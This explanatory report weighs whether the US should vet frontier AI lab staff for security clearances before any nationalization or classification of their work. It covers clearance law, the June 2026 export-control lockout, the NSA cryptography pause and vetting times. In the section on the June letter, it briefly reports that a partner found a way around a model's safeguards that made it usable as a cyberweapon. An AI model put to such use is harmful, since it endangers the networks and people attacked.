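# Should governments vet frontier AI staff now, in case AI development is nationalized or classified?

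## What does pre-clearing AI staff mean, and what is the argument for it?

Pre-clearing means vetting people for access to classified information before they have any classified work to do. In AI policy, this means vetting the staff of frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The problem this would solve has not yet fully occurred, so it is easiest to explain with a hypothetical example.

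Pre-clearing AI staff means vetting them and granting them security clearances before any decision to classify their work. Without it, a researcher who has spent two years on a new way of training models could find that the government has classified the project and that she can't open the files, even those she wrote, because she has no clearance. The government would then look into her finances, relatives and foreign contacts, and until it finished she could draw her salary and work on something else. Losing one researcher this way would be a nuisance, but if most of a company's technical staff lost access in the same week, the work would either stop or continue without the people who understand it, including whoever was checking the model for dangerous behavior.

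### Clearance, classification and nationalization

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. The US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage a leak would do. Some intelligence material, labeled "sensitive compartmented information", carries extra restrictions. Before the government decides, investigators check a person's criminal record and finances, and they may interview friends and relatives or ask for a polygraph test (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025, *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*).

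People can't apply for a security clearance themselves. A sponsor, either a government agency or a cleared company working for one, has to request it and state why the person needs it. This is awkward for pre-clearing, because the researcher doesn't need a clearance before that Monday.

A clearance alone wouldn't give her access to her files either. Whoever is responsible for the information must also agree that she needs that particular piece of it for her work, a requirement officials call need to know. Her employer needs a facility clearance, which is the government's approval for the company itself to handle classified information. Without one, the company can't sponsor her and has nowhere lawful to keep the files, so clearing her in advance wouldn't help. Even with one, the government could decide that she needs to see only a small part of what she saw before.

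Classification is a legal decision that information must stay secret for national security, so that only cleared people may see it. The executive order behind most US classification covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A private company's own research ordinarily falls outside the order unless a contract, a new law or some other form of government control brings it in. Nuclear weapons data is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the start, whoever produces it. Classification could leave a laboratory's staff with the same employer, pay and stock options, but it would restrict what they could read, where they could read it, and what they could publish or tell colleagues. It would affect foreign nationals most, because they generally cannot get a US clearance. At most, they can get a Limited Access Authorization,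 which lets them see only specified classified information.

Nationalization means the state takes ownership or direct command of frontier AI development. It doesn't by itself make anything secret, and the US government runs plenty of open science. But people who imagine a state AI project nearly always imagine a secret one, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might come to control the labs, argues that this model is unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that the government will instead tighten its control step by step over companies that stay in private hands. In that case, classification might well arrive one subject or team at a time.

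Something close to the piecemeal version may already be under way. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report of December 6, 2026 that the National Security Agency, the US code-making and code-breaking agency, is weighing rules that could require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. According to Reuters' two unnamed sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Reuters could not tell whether the proposals would become formal rules, or who would enforce them. If the proposals did become rules, some researchers would be in roughly the same position as the researcher in the invented case, even though the ownership of their company had not changed.

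A lockout did happen in June 2026, though by a different legal route, export controls. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it would need an export license to release two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody, and it also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The episode is decent evidence that a government can shut staff out of their own company's models overnight, but poor evidence for clearances as the remedy, because access depended on citizenship and the foreign employees who lost it could not have held an ordinary clearance anyway.

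### Vetting that already goes on

Pre-clearing is easily confused with the vetting that AI companies do today because they fear spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. The government has offered to help with this vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists "personnel vetting" among the things agencies may do for willing companies.

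Company vetting and clearance investigations have much the same purpose, which is to assess whether a person might hand secrets to a foreign power. But a company's approval can only give an employee access to the company's own secrets, such as the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), and not to classified information. The rules also differ. A company can vet a foreign national and decide to trust him. It can also scale the check to the job, as Just Security recommends, by checking immigration status and government watch lists for most staff, reviewing foreign contacts more closely for those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests, and applying the hardest scrutiny to the few who could steal the weights. But companies in California must follow state employment law, which is poorly suited to counterintelligence checks. A company that buys an investigative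 report on an employee must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the employee ask for a copy.

Pre-clearance also differs from clearing staff for existing government contracts. An engineer who adapts a model for an intelligence agency gets a clearance because she has classified work to do, so her sponsor can easily justify it. A company that does such work will have some cleared employees, but they are the people the contract required and may not include those designing the next model.

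### The argument in five premises

The case for pre-clearing comes to this:

1. A state project, or the classification of frontier AI work, is likely enough to be worth preparing for.
2. It would arrive with less warning than vetting takes.
3. People cleared now would still be cleared when the day came, and would still be the right people.
4. No cheaper step would do as well.
5. The harms of acting early are smaller than the gain.

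The argument needs every one of them, and a bit of arithmetic shows how they lean on each other. Call the chance of a takeover or classification *p*, the share of pre-cleared people who are still cleared and still needed at that point *f*, the time vetting takes *v*, and the warning *w*. The working time that pre-clearing can expect to save, per person cleared, is then

*p* × *f* × (*v* − *w*),

or nothing at all if the warning is as long as the vetting. Suppose, with numbers picked only for illustration, that the chance is 20%, that half the people are still the right ones, that vetting takes nine months and that the government gives three months' notice. The result is 0.2 × 0.5 × 6, or 0.6 of a month for each person cleared.

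How much that matters depends on the person. An expected half-month is worth a good deal of paperwork for the few people a training run can't proceed without, but it may not be for the thousandth engineer. The formula can also undercount, because a team that loses half its members for six months may get much less than half its work done. Premise 4 then subtracts whatever a simpler step would have saved, such as provisional clearances granted after the first checks. Premise 5 sets what remains against the drawbacks, including some that can't be measured in working time, such as the chance that preparing for a takeover makes one more likely.

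Someone who thinks a state project is quite likely could still reject pre-clearing, because they expect long warning or expect the cleared staff to have left before the project began. Pre-clearing a small enough group could also appeal to someone who thinks a state project is unlikely.

### Who has argued for it

Few if any people seem to have put all five premises together in print. The existing proposals for clearances, or something like them, come from people with rather different worries.

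Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, come nearest to making this argument. Their firm, Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how a US government project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every task) might work, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Many of the specialists are anonymous and parts of the published version are blacked out, so readers can't check much of the evidence. Harris and Harris think that if a national project comes, the need for it "will be recognized abruptly", and they say the project would have to clear everyone who works on it. They also report that several national security and intelligence professionals called the existing process for Top Secret clearances too slow. Together, these claims amount to premise 2 and a reason why it matters.

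They want a better vetting process, rather than for the government to start putting lab staff through the existing one now. They want private firms to run the checks, using sources they say official investigators neglect (dark web material, phone advertising data and a lot of ordinary public information), and the government to certify the results. They think an executive order could probably do this, and that it should also let labs hire and dismiss people based on the checks without facing lawsuits. They suggest greatly expanding Limited Access Authorizations for foreign researchers. They go further on data center staff, saying that "cleared" contractors needn't hold actual government clearances because a well-chosen private provider does a better job much faster.

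If Harris and Harris are right about that last point, premise 4 is doubtful. A fast private check, ready to run when the work is nationalized or classified, would be a cheaper step that does as well, and nobody would need to hold a clearance for years beforehand. But they give no figures for how much faster or better the private checks are, and such a check helps a locked-out researcher only if the government has agreed to accept it. That agreement would also have to be set up in advance, and doing so is arguably more useful than clearing any particular person.

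In the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects the government to take charge of AI development eventually, lists strict vetting and security clearances among the protections that advanced AI will need. These protections are meant to stop China and other states from stealing model weights and research secrets, but two of the essay's claims also bear on pre-clearing. First, Aschenbrenner argues that Washington will sooner or later demand a security crackdown, and that imposing extreme measures "from a standing start" will slow research far more than building them up gradually. This argument is about security as a whole, including air-gapped data centers, so it applies to clearances only if they can also be phased in. Second, although thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, Aschenbrenner guesses that only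 dozens at a given lab truly need the key details of a given breakthrough. If that is roughly right, a pre-clearing program could be quite small.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, is also mainly worried about theft. Arnold, a political scientist, proposes federal vetting and clearance for people who work on the riskiest models, and a new classification system that would treat those models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold thinks a full Manhattan Project "may not be necessary". Under this proposal, the clearances would come at the same time as the secrecy rather than before it, and Arnold doesn't discuss what staff would do while they waited to be cleared. If the government adopted the proposal quickly, it could cause the lockout that pre-clearing is supposed to prevent.

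Tschirhart and Stockton ask what security a Manhattan Project for AI would require. They note that the standard government background check can take months or years, but they don't say that vetting should start now. Their main expert, Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, told them that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models, because most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights. This fits Aschenbrenner's guess, but Nevo was describing what good security requires, and a government in a hurry might classify far more than that.

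Clearing experts early could also serve a different purpose, which is crisis response. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that the US government could need outside AI experts within days or weeks, for instance after the theft of a model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. According to LawAI, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes from six months to over a year. It therefore proposed a national reserve corps of experts who already hold clearances. This is the most literal call for clearing people before they are needed, and its reasoning parallels the five premises, with an emergency in place of a government takeover. But the reservists would leave their jobs for short periods of government service. The corps would help the government in an emergency, and a company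 whose own work had become secret would benefit only if it happened to employ some of them.

Labs have asked for clearances, but it is easy to read too much into their requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both sent the White House recommendations for its AI Action Plan in March 2025. Anthropic (2025) included the line "Expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration". The line appears in a list of measures to protect labs from theft, near a request for classified channels through which labs and intelligence agencies could share warnings about threats. "Collaboration" here evidently means work of this kind, and the passage does not mention a state project.

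Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the government to speed up facility clearances for frontier labs, which cover the company and not its staff and which Lehane said can take a year or longer. OpenAI's immediate commercial purpose was to work with national security agencies on pilot projects and on custom models trained with classified data. A faster facility clearance would also matter a lot if AI work were suddenly classified, because a company without one can't sponsor anyone for a personal clearance. But it would have left most of OpenAI's researchers without personal clearances.

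## How likely is a state takeover or classification, and how much warning would there be?

"State takeover" covers very different events, and someone could be nearly sure of one but doubtful about another. The events also differ in how many people would suddenly need clearances, which matters about as much as their likelihood when deciding whether to clear staff in advance. A single national project could take in the core research staff of every leading lab, while secrecy over one line of research, such as code-breaking, might affect a few dozen people at each lab.

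### A single state project

In the best-known forecast, Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 (*Situational Awareness*, "IV. The Project"). AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

Aschenbrenner argues first from security. He says a startup can't hold off an all-out Chinese espionage effort, and that officials will insist on locking down the labs once they discover how deeply foreign spies have penetrated them. He also thinks no government will leave a chief executive or a nonprofit board in command of what amounts to its most powerful weapon. If AI then starts to improve very quickly, he expects that someone will have to make hard safety decisions every week using ambiguous data. He thinks regulation is too slow for that, and that competing companies would be tempted to race ahead.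 He also expects the country to want a state project to keep its lead over authoritarian rivals and stop the technology from spreading.

This forecast depends on officials coming to believe that superintelligence is close. Aschenbrenner expects jumps in capabilities and a frightening demonstration to convince them, and he may be right.

He doesn't think the state has to own anything. The labs might work for the Pentagon the way Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies. Either way, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, go through "extreme vetting", accept constant monitoring, and work in a SCIF, a facility for handling compartmented intelligence. The people who run the computing clusters and maintain the training code would presumably need clearances too, so the total could be much higher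 than a few hundred.

So far, Aschenbrenner's forecast has been more accurate about the mood in Washington than about government control of the labs. He expected the mood to turn somber around 2026 or 2027. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). But the leading labs are still separate private companies, and the task force's announced duties include reaching out to consumer and religious groups, which is very different from running a lab.

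People who expect soft nationalization think a single project is unlikely ever to happen, because the companies are worth trillions of dollars, their AI labs are closely tied to the rest of their business, and American officials mostly believe in private competition. They also think ownership would add little if the government already controlled the uses it cares about, such as cyberattacks and weapons. But while these obstacles would deter a moderately worried government, they probably wouldn't deter a terrified one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how frightened officials will become.

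### Gradual control

Under soft nationalization the government would add one power at a time. Who needs a clearance depends on the power, and some powers would require no clearances. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Shares in OpenAI would give the government a claim on its profits and perhaps a vote, but they wouldn't make the research more secret. Ackerman (2026) calls for outright nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, on the grounds that oligarchs shouldn't hold a weapon of mass destruction, but even a state that owned a lab could still let it publish.

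Government testing of new models would require security clearances for a few staff, mainly those who discuss classified threats with the testers. A security rule covering everyone with access to model weights could require clearances for hundreds of people.

Some of these powers already exist. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA's role goes further than the public knows, that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several". VandeHei doesn't name the models or the people who described this, so it's hard to say how much control it amounts to.

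Some form of soft nationalization is therefore close to certain, and arguably already here. This supports premise 1 less than it might seem to, because many forms don't change the staff's access.

### Secrecy for one line of research

The government could also classify a single subject and leave the rest of the lab's work unclassified. Code-breaking is the current example, but the government could do the same with research on finding software vulnerabilities or tests of whether a model can help design a weapon.

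The number of people who would need clearances depends on what the secret was. If it was a result, such as a flaw in a particular cipher, only those who had seen it or were building on it would need them. If it was a model's ability to find such flaws, the group would be much larger, because the same general model also writes software and answers tax questions. Those who trained or test the model would arguably need clearances too, and it isn't obvious where an official would draw the line. A lab that expected to need 20 clearances might need 300.

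### What the government can lawfully classify

A president can't simply stamp a company's research secret. Executive Order 13526, which governs most US classification, sets four conditions:

- An official with classification authority has to make the decision.
- The information has to fall under one of the subjects on the order's list.
- The official has to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.
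- The information has to belong to the US government, come from it or from someone working for it, or be under its control.

A lot of frontier AI research would meet the first three conditions. The list of subjects includes cryptology, as well as scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Officials could easily describe the harm from a stolen code-breaking model.

The last condition is the obstacle, because the order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. A training method that Google's staff invented with Google's money didn't originate with any agency. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, but that wouldn't exempt much of what worries the NSA.

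The government usually meets the ownership condition through a contract, which lets an agency classify what a lab produces under it. A contract to adapt a model for an intelligence agency wouldn't cover the underlying general model or the research behind it. But a lab could sign a much broader contract, willingly or under pressure, and Aschenbrenner's joint venture would presumably work this way. Lab staff could also need clearances under a less formal arrangement. If NSA mathematicians wanted to tell a lab which of its findings match something the agency already knows, they would be sharing government secrets, so the lab employees they spoke to would need clearances even though the lab's own results would still belong to the company.

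The Atomic Energy Act makes "restricted data" secret from the moment it is created, no matter who owns it. The term covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether the Act can silence private people who hold no government secrets.

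The Act covers little of an AI lab's work. A team checking whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon might produce restricted data by accident, but a better training method isn't nuclear data, however dangerous the model. To restrict such methods, Congress would have to pass a comparable law for AI, which is roughly what Arnold's proposed classification system would need. Anyone the law silenced could then bring the free-speech challenge that the courts never settled in 1979.

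Invention secrecy orders can cover private work on any subject, but only if someone applies to patent it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can review patent applications and ask for an order that withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The orders normally last up to a year, and the Patent Office can renew them. Several thousand are in force at any time. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one after applying to patent a cipher device. The government lifted it within two months, after protests. An AI lab can mostly avoid these orders by not applying for patents, and labs already tend to keep their best training methods as trade secrets.

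None of these routes lets the government classify most of a private lab's research without the lab's agreement or a new law. The route it has used is export controls, which don't make information secret and restrict access by citizenship and residence instead of by clearance. But they need no contract or new law, at least if the Commerce Department is right about its own powers.

### The June letter

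There were hints of trouble before the department acted against Anthropic. Just Security cites a report in The Information that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, and that industry pushback kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, 2026).

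Three days later, on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to require a license for any foreign person's access. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern, and Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a license requirement on one company immediately and in private, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

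*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified this. The government says that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the method exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

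Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's own staff in two steps. On June 26, another letter from him let the company's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. It left the controls on Fable 5 in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Lutnick lifted those on June 30 after Anthropic accepted conditions, which DW says included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. The legal bar on foreign staff lasted 14 days for Mythos 5, the stronger model, and 18 days for Fable 5, the public one.

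Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this, but their doubts are mostly about customers. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

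The government's legal case for locking out staff is strongest for those who handle model weights. The Harvard Law Review essay distinguishes them from ordinary users and accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, but warns that controlling them might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026 and was still pending in Congress at the end of June, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. If it became law, Commerce would have a much stronger legal basis for repeating the June order against users abroad. The bill wouldn't classify any research or set up clearances for lab staff. It would also change little for foreign employees in the US who work with the weights, since existing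 rules probably cover them already.

The department's critics mostly objected to the process. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive a compulsory version of the voluntary model review in the June 2 order, with even less process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter hadn't required a review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

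Anthropic's foreign staff had no usable warning. They might have read that officials were considering restrictions on people like them, but nothing indicated which company would be affected or on which day, and the government had apparently approved the model that same week.

The formula for the time that pre-clearing saves also assumes that a lockout lasts until vetting is over. This one lasted about two weeks because the government changed its mind. Even if clearances had been the remedy, holding one would have saved each person at most those two weeks. The saving per person is therefore the smaller of *v* − *w* and the length of the lockout. When officials impose a restriction in a hurry, the lockout may well be shorter than *v* − *w*.

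### The cryptography pause

The second case developed more slowly and is much closer to the situation pre-clearing is meant for. As late as July 28, 2026, Anthropic was still openly publishing research on using AI to find cryptographic weaknesses. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

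VandeHei reports that the labs and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The labs hadn't broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to pause.

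The pauses followed in October and November, and the public learned of them through a series of news reports. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on November 30, and The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 6, Reuters also named Google and reported the proposal for clearances. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries that Reuters report at length.

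Reuters' two sources say that all three companies paused, but VandeHei says it's unclear whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention a pause in their joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. So some employees have probably already lost access to colleagues' work by their employer's decision, with no clearance rule in force.

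In addition to covering clearances, the NSA's draft would limit how far commercial users can search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The agency is also considering requiring that it see any significant finding first. Besides the doubts about formal status and enforcement, Reuters couldn't establish how widely the agency intends to apply the rules. Their scope is the most important unknown here, because rules about particular results would affect far fewer people than rules about a model's abilities. It's also unclear what level of clearance the agency has in mind and who would sponsor the researchers.

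It is also unclear what legal power the NSA would use. Cryptology is on the executive order's list of subjects, but the labs' own discoveries don't meet the ownership condition unless the labs did the work for the government. Reuters notes that clearance requirements are common for private employees on sensitive government work, but that the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A binding rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the US government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs.

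The agency may not need legal power if the companies agree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast broadcast on December 6 that encryption was a special case, and that the government has rightly claimed the power to decide who sees what, and when. A lab is unlikely to go to court over the ownership condition if its leader holds this view.

Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that major industry figures and independent experts object to research controls because they think the controls would hurt national security. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans couldn't, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Reuters' sources also described frustration among researchers at the labs. One said the pause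 had set Anthropic back nearly two months. The other said the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers in a way that barred them from reading it. This is a version of the hypothetical researcher's problem in which citizenship also matters.

A clearance wouldn't have helped anyone during the pause, because the work stopped for everybody. It would matter if the NSA ended the pause by letting only cleared people resume. Those who already held clearances, perhaps from earlier government jobs, could go back to work that week, while their colleagues waited. For this group, the case for early vetting is unlikely to get much more concrete before there is an actual rule.

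### Forecasts

The most relevant public forecast is on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions. *Will the US government mandate security clearance from the employees* (2025) asks whether, before 2028, the government will require clearances for the employees who lead research and development of the top models at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. In August 2025 the community put this at 40%, with a range of 24% to 55%, based on only 60 forecasters.

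That number is old, and time alone should have brought it down. Suppose the forecasters thought the risk was spread evenly from August 2025 to the end of 2027, a span of about 28.6 months. No mandate had come by early December 2026, which leaves about 12.8 months. The chance for the remaining period is then

1 − 0.6^(12.8/28.6) ≈ 20%.

The events of 2026 raise the odds, probably by a lot. As of August 2025, no administration had cut lab staff off from their own models, and nobody had reported an NSA draft that included clearances. How much to raise the estimate is a judgment call. About a third seems defensible, but the wording of the question makes it easy to be wrong, because a clearance rule for cryptographers might not cover the people who lead work on the main models.

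The secret state project that Aschenbrenner forecasts would almost certainly require research leaders to hold clearances. Anybody who gives a clearance mandate a one-in-three chance before 2028 should therefore give the project a lower chance over the same period. Aschenbrenner gave no probability, but wrote as though the project were close to inevitable.

A clearance rule for some narrow field is the most likely of the three. The NSA has already shared a draft with the companies, and at least one of them seems willing to go along with it. Even odds within a year or so seems a reasonable guess, but it rests on two unnamed sources. Scenarios that would require clearing more people are less likely, which weakens the case for a broad pre-clearing program.

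### How much warning

Aschenbrenner offers two historical comparisons for how a state project might arrive, with very different amounts of warning. In early 2020 officials were dismissing Covid, and within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. The atomic bomb project took much longer to start, and anyone close to the physics had two years' warning. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, the government formed a committee that achieved little, the British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale American effort began only that December.

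A state AI project would probably fall somewhere in between. Aschenbrenner thinks Congress will likely have to be involved because of the sums of money, and spending trillions is hard to hide. People who expect soft nationalization think government involvement will build up over two to five years, and that a jump from ordinary regulation to full control within a couple of months is possible but unlikely. But a long build-up can still end in a sudden decision, as when Anthropic's foreign staff got about 90 minutes' notice after months of rising tension.

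The law also provides some warning, at least for classification. The government can't classify a private lab's research without a contract, a new law or the company's consent, so it has to negotiate or legislate first. In the cryptography case, the NSA sent its proposals to the companies before imposing anything. Export controls arrive faster because they don't require those steps. The quickest restriction on record was an export control, and a clearance would have done nothing about it, so premise 2 is weaker for classification than the June letter suggests.

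The time available for vetting also depends on when a sponsor learns of a coming restriction, because researchers can't start their own vetting. Researchers may hear nothing until the day it happens, but the sponsor may be the agency planning it. The NSA had known about the labs' cryptography results since the summer. If it had begun vetting their cryptographers then, and had lawful grounds to sponsor them, LawAI's estimates suggest that by December many of those who needed only a Secret clearance would have been finished or nearly so, while most of those who needed a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence would still have been waiting.

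## How quickly could staff be cleared once the need arose?

An AI lab employee who has never held a clearance would currently wait about eight months for Top Secret, or six and a half for Secret, in the ordinary US process. A government in a hurry could probably complete a full clearance in two or three months and grant provisional access in a few weeks. Premise 2 of the argument holds only if vetting takes longer than the warning time, so it depends heavily on which of these speeds applies.

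### From questionnaire to decision

The process starts when a sponsor opens a case and the employee fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Company employees' forms usually go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that carries out most federal background investigations. About 3% of cases come back for mistakes such as missing fingerprints or incomplete forms, and each takes 12.5 days on average to fix, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting.

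Investigators then check the answers against official records and, for a Top Secret clearance, normally interview the applicant and people who know them. Finally, an adjudicator weighs any problems in the file against the rest of the person's record and decides whether to grant the clearance.

The closest match to lab staff is the employees of defense contractors. ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances, published the latest averages for them, which DCSA presented to an industry committee in the second half of 2026:

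| Days spent on | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

At both levels, people wait longer for adjudication than for investigation, which limits how much faster investigations would help. Even if investigations took no time, a Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days.

The government-wide figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council reports that Top Secret-level cases took an average of 148 days from start to finish in January to March 2026, and Secret-level cases took 85. But those averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, and ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that they include a very large number of military recruits. Investigators presumably have less to check for a 19-year-old recruit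 than for a 35-year-old researcher with relatives in three countries.

It's hard to tell whether the wait for contractors is getting longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last three months of 2025, but again only for the fastest 90% of cases. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has warned that official timing data aren't reliable enough for proper oversight (GAO). Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* reports that 36 of the 42 statistics the auditors sampled from 2024 were wrong, a third of them by 20% or more. Agencies say they have since corrected the method, but eight months is still a rough figure.

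DCSA had 121,000 investigations pending in the quarter that ended in June 2026, up from 101,000 a quarter earlier but down from 259,000 in mid-2024. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter. Follow-ups on alerts about people who already hold clearances, which had tripled to 27,000, may account for most of the gap. On either count the backlog is growing again, and the council expects this to slow investigations.

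Even after someone has a Top Secret clearance, the agency responsible for a body of compartmented intelligence decides separately whether they may see it, and may want a polygraph first. Jones found no published figure for how long those decisions take. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process* tells job applicants to expect the whole process to take 9 to 12 months, and warns that already having a clearance may not speed it up. Lab cryptographers who needed to see the NSA's own secrets might face a similar wait, though they wouldn't be applying for jobs there.

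An urgent need for staff doesn't guarantee that they will be cleared quickly. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend US networks, was trying to rebuild after staff cuts but had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

All of these times apply only if the lab already has a facility clearance. DCSA's target is to vet companies within 14 days in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest. If a lab instead had to wait the year or longer that OpenAI's Lehane described, the speed of personal clearances would hardly matter.

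### Starting work before the investigation ends

The council estimates that about 80% of people who go through federal vetting can start work before the final decision, after a preliminary determination based on a clean form, fingerprints and the most useful record checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data, so the percentage is uncertain. In April to June 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 24 days for Top Secret-level cases and 11 days for Secret-level ones.

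Contractors' employees need an interim clearance instead, which is a separate decision, and nobody publishes how long that decision takes. Under the rule Jones describes, the government can grant an interim clearance only to a US citizen, and only if nothing adverse has turned up. The clearance normally lasts at most a year, and the government can withdraw it at any time. The employee cannot appeal the withdrawal.

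An interim Secret clearance also doesn't cover nuclear weapons data, NATO information or communications security material, which includes the codes and keys that protect government messages. An interim Top Secret clearance covers those three categories only up to the Secret level, and only for someone who already has a final Secret clearance. For compartmented intelligence, the agency that controls access decides whether an interim clearance is enough.

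These exceptions could apply if the NSA restricted the labs' code-breaking research, because it might well treat some of the material as communications security or compartmented intelligence. Interim clearances could therefore be least useful for the restriction that is most likely to happen soon. A researcher who already had just a final Secret clearance would be in a noticeably better position than one starting from nothing.

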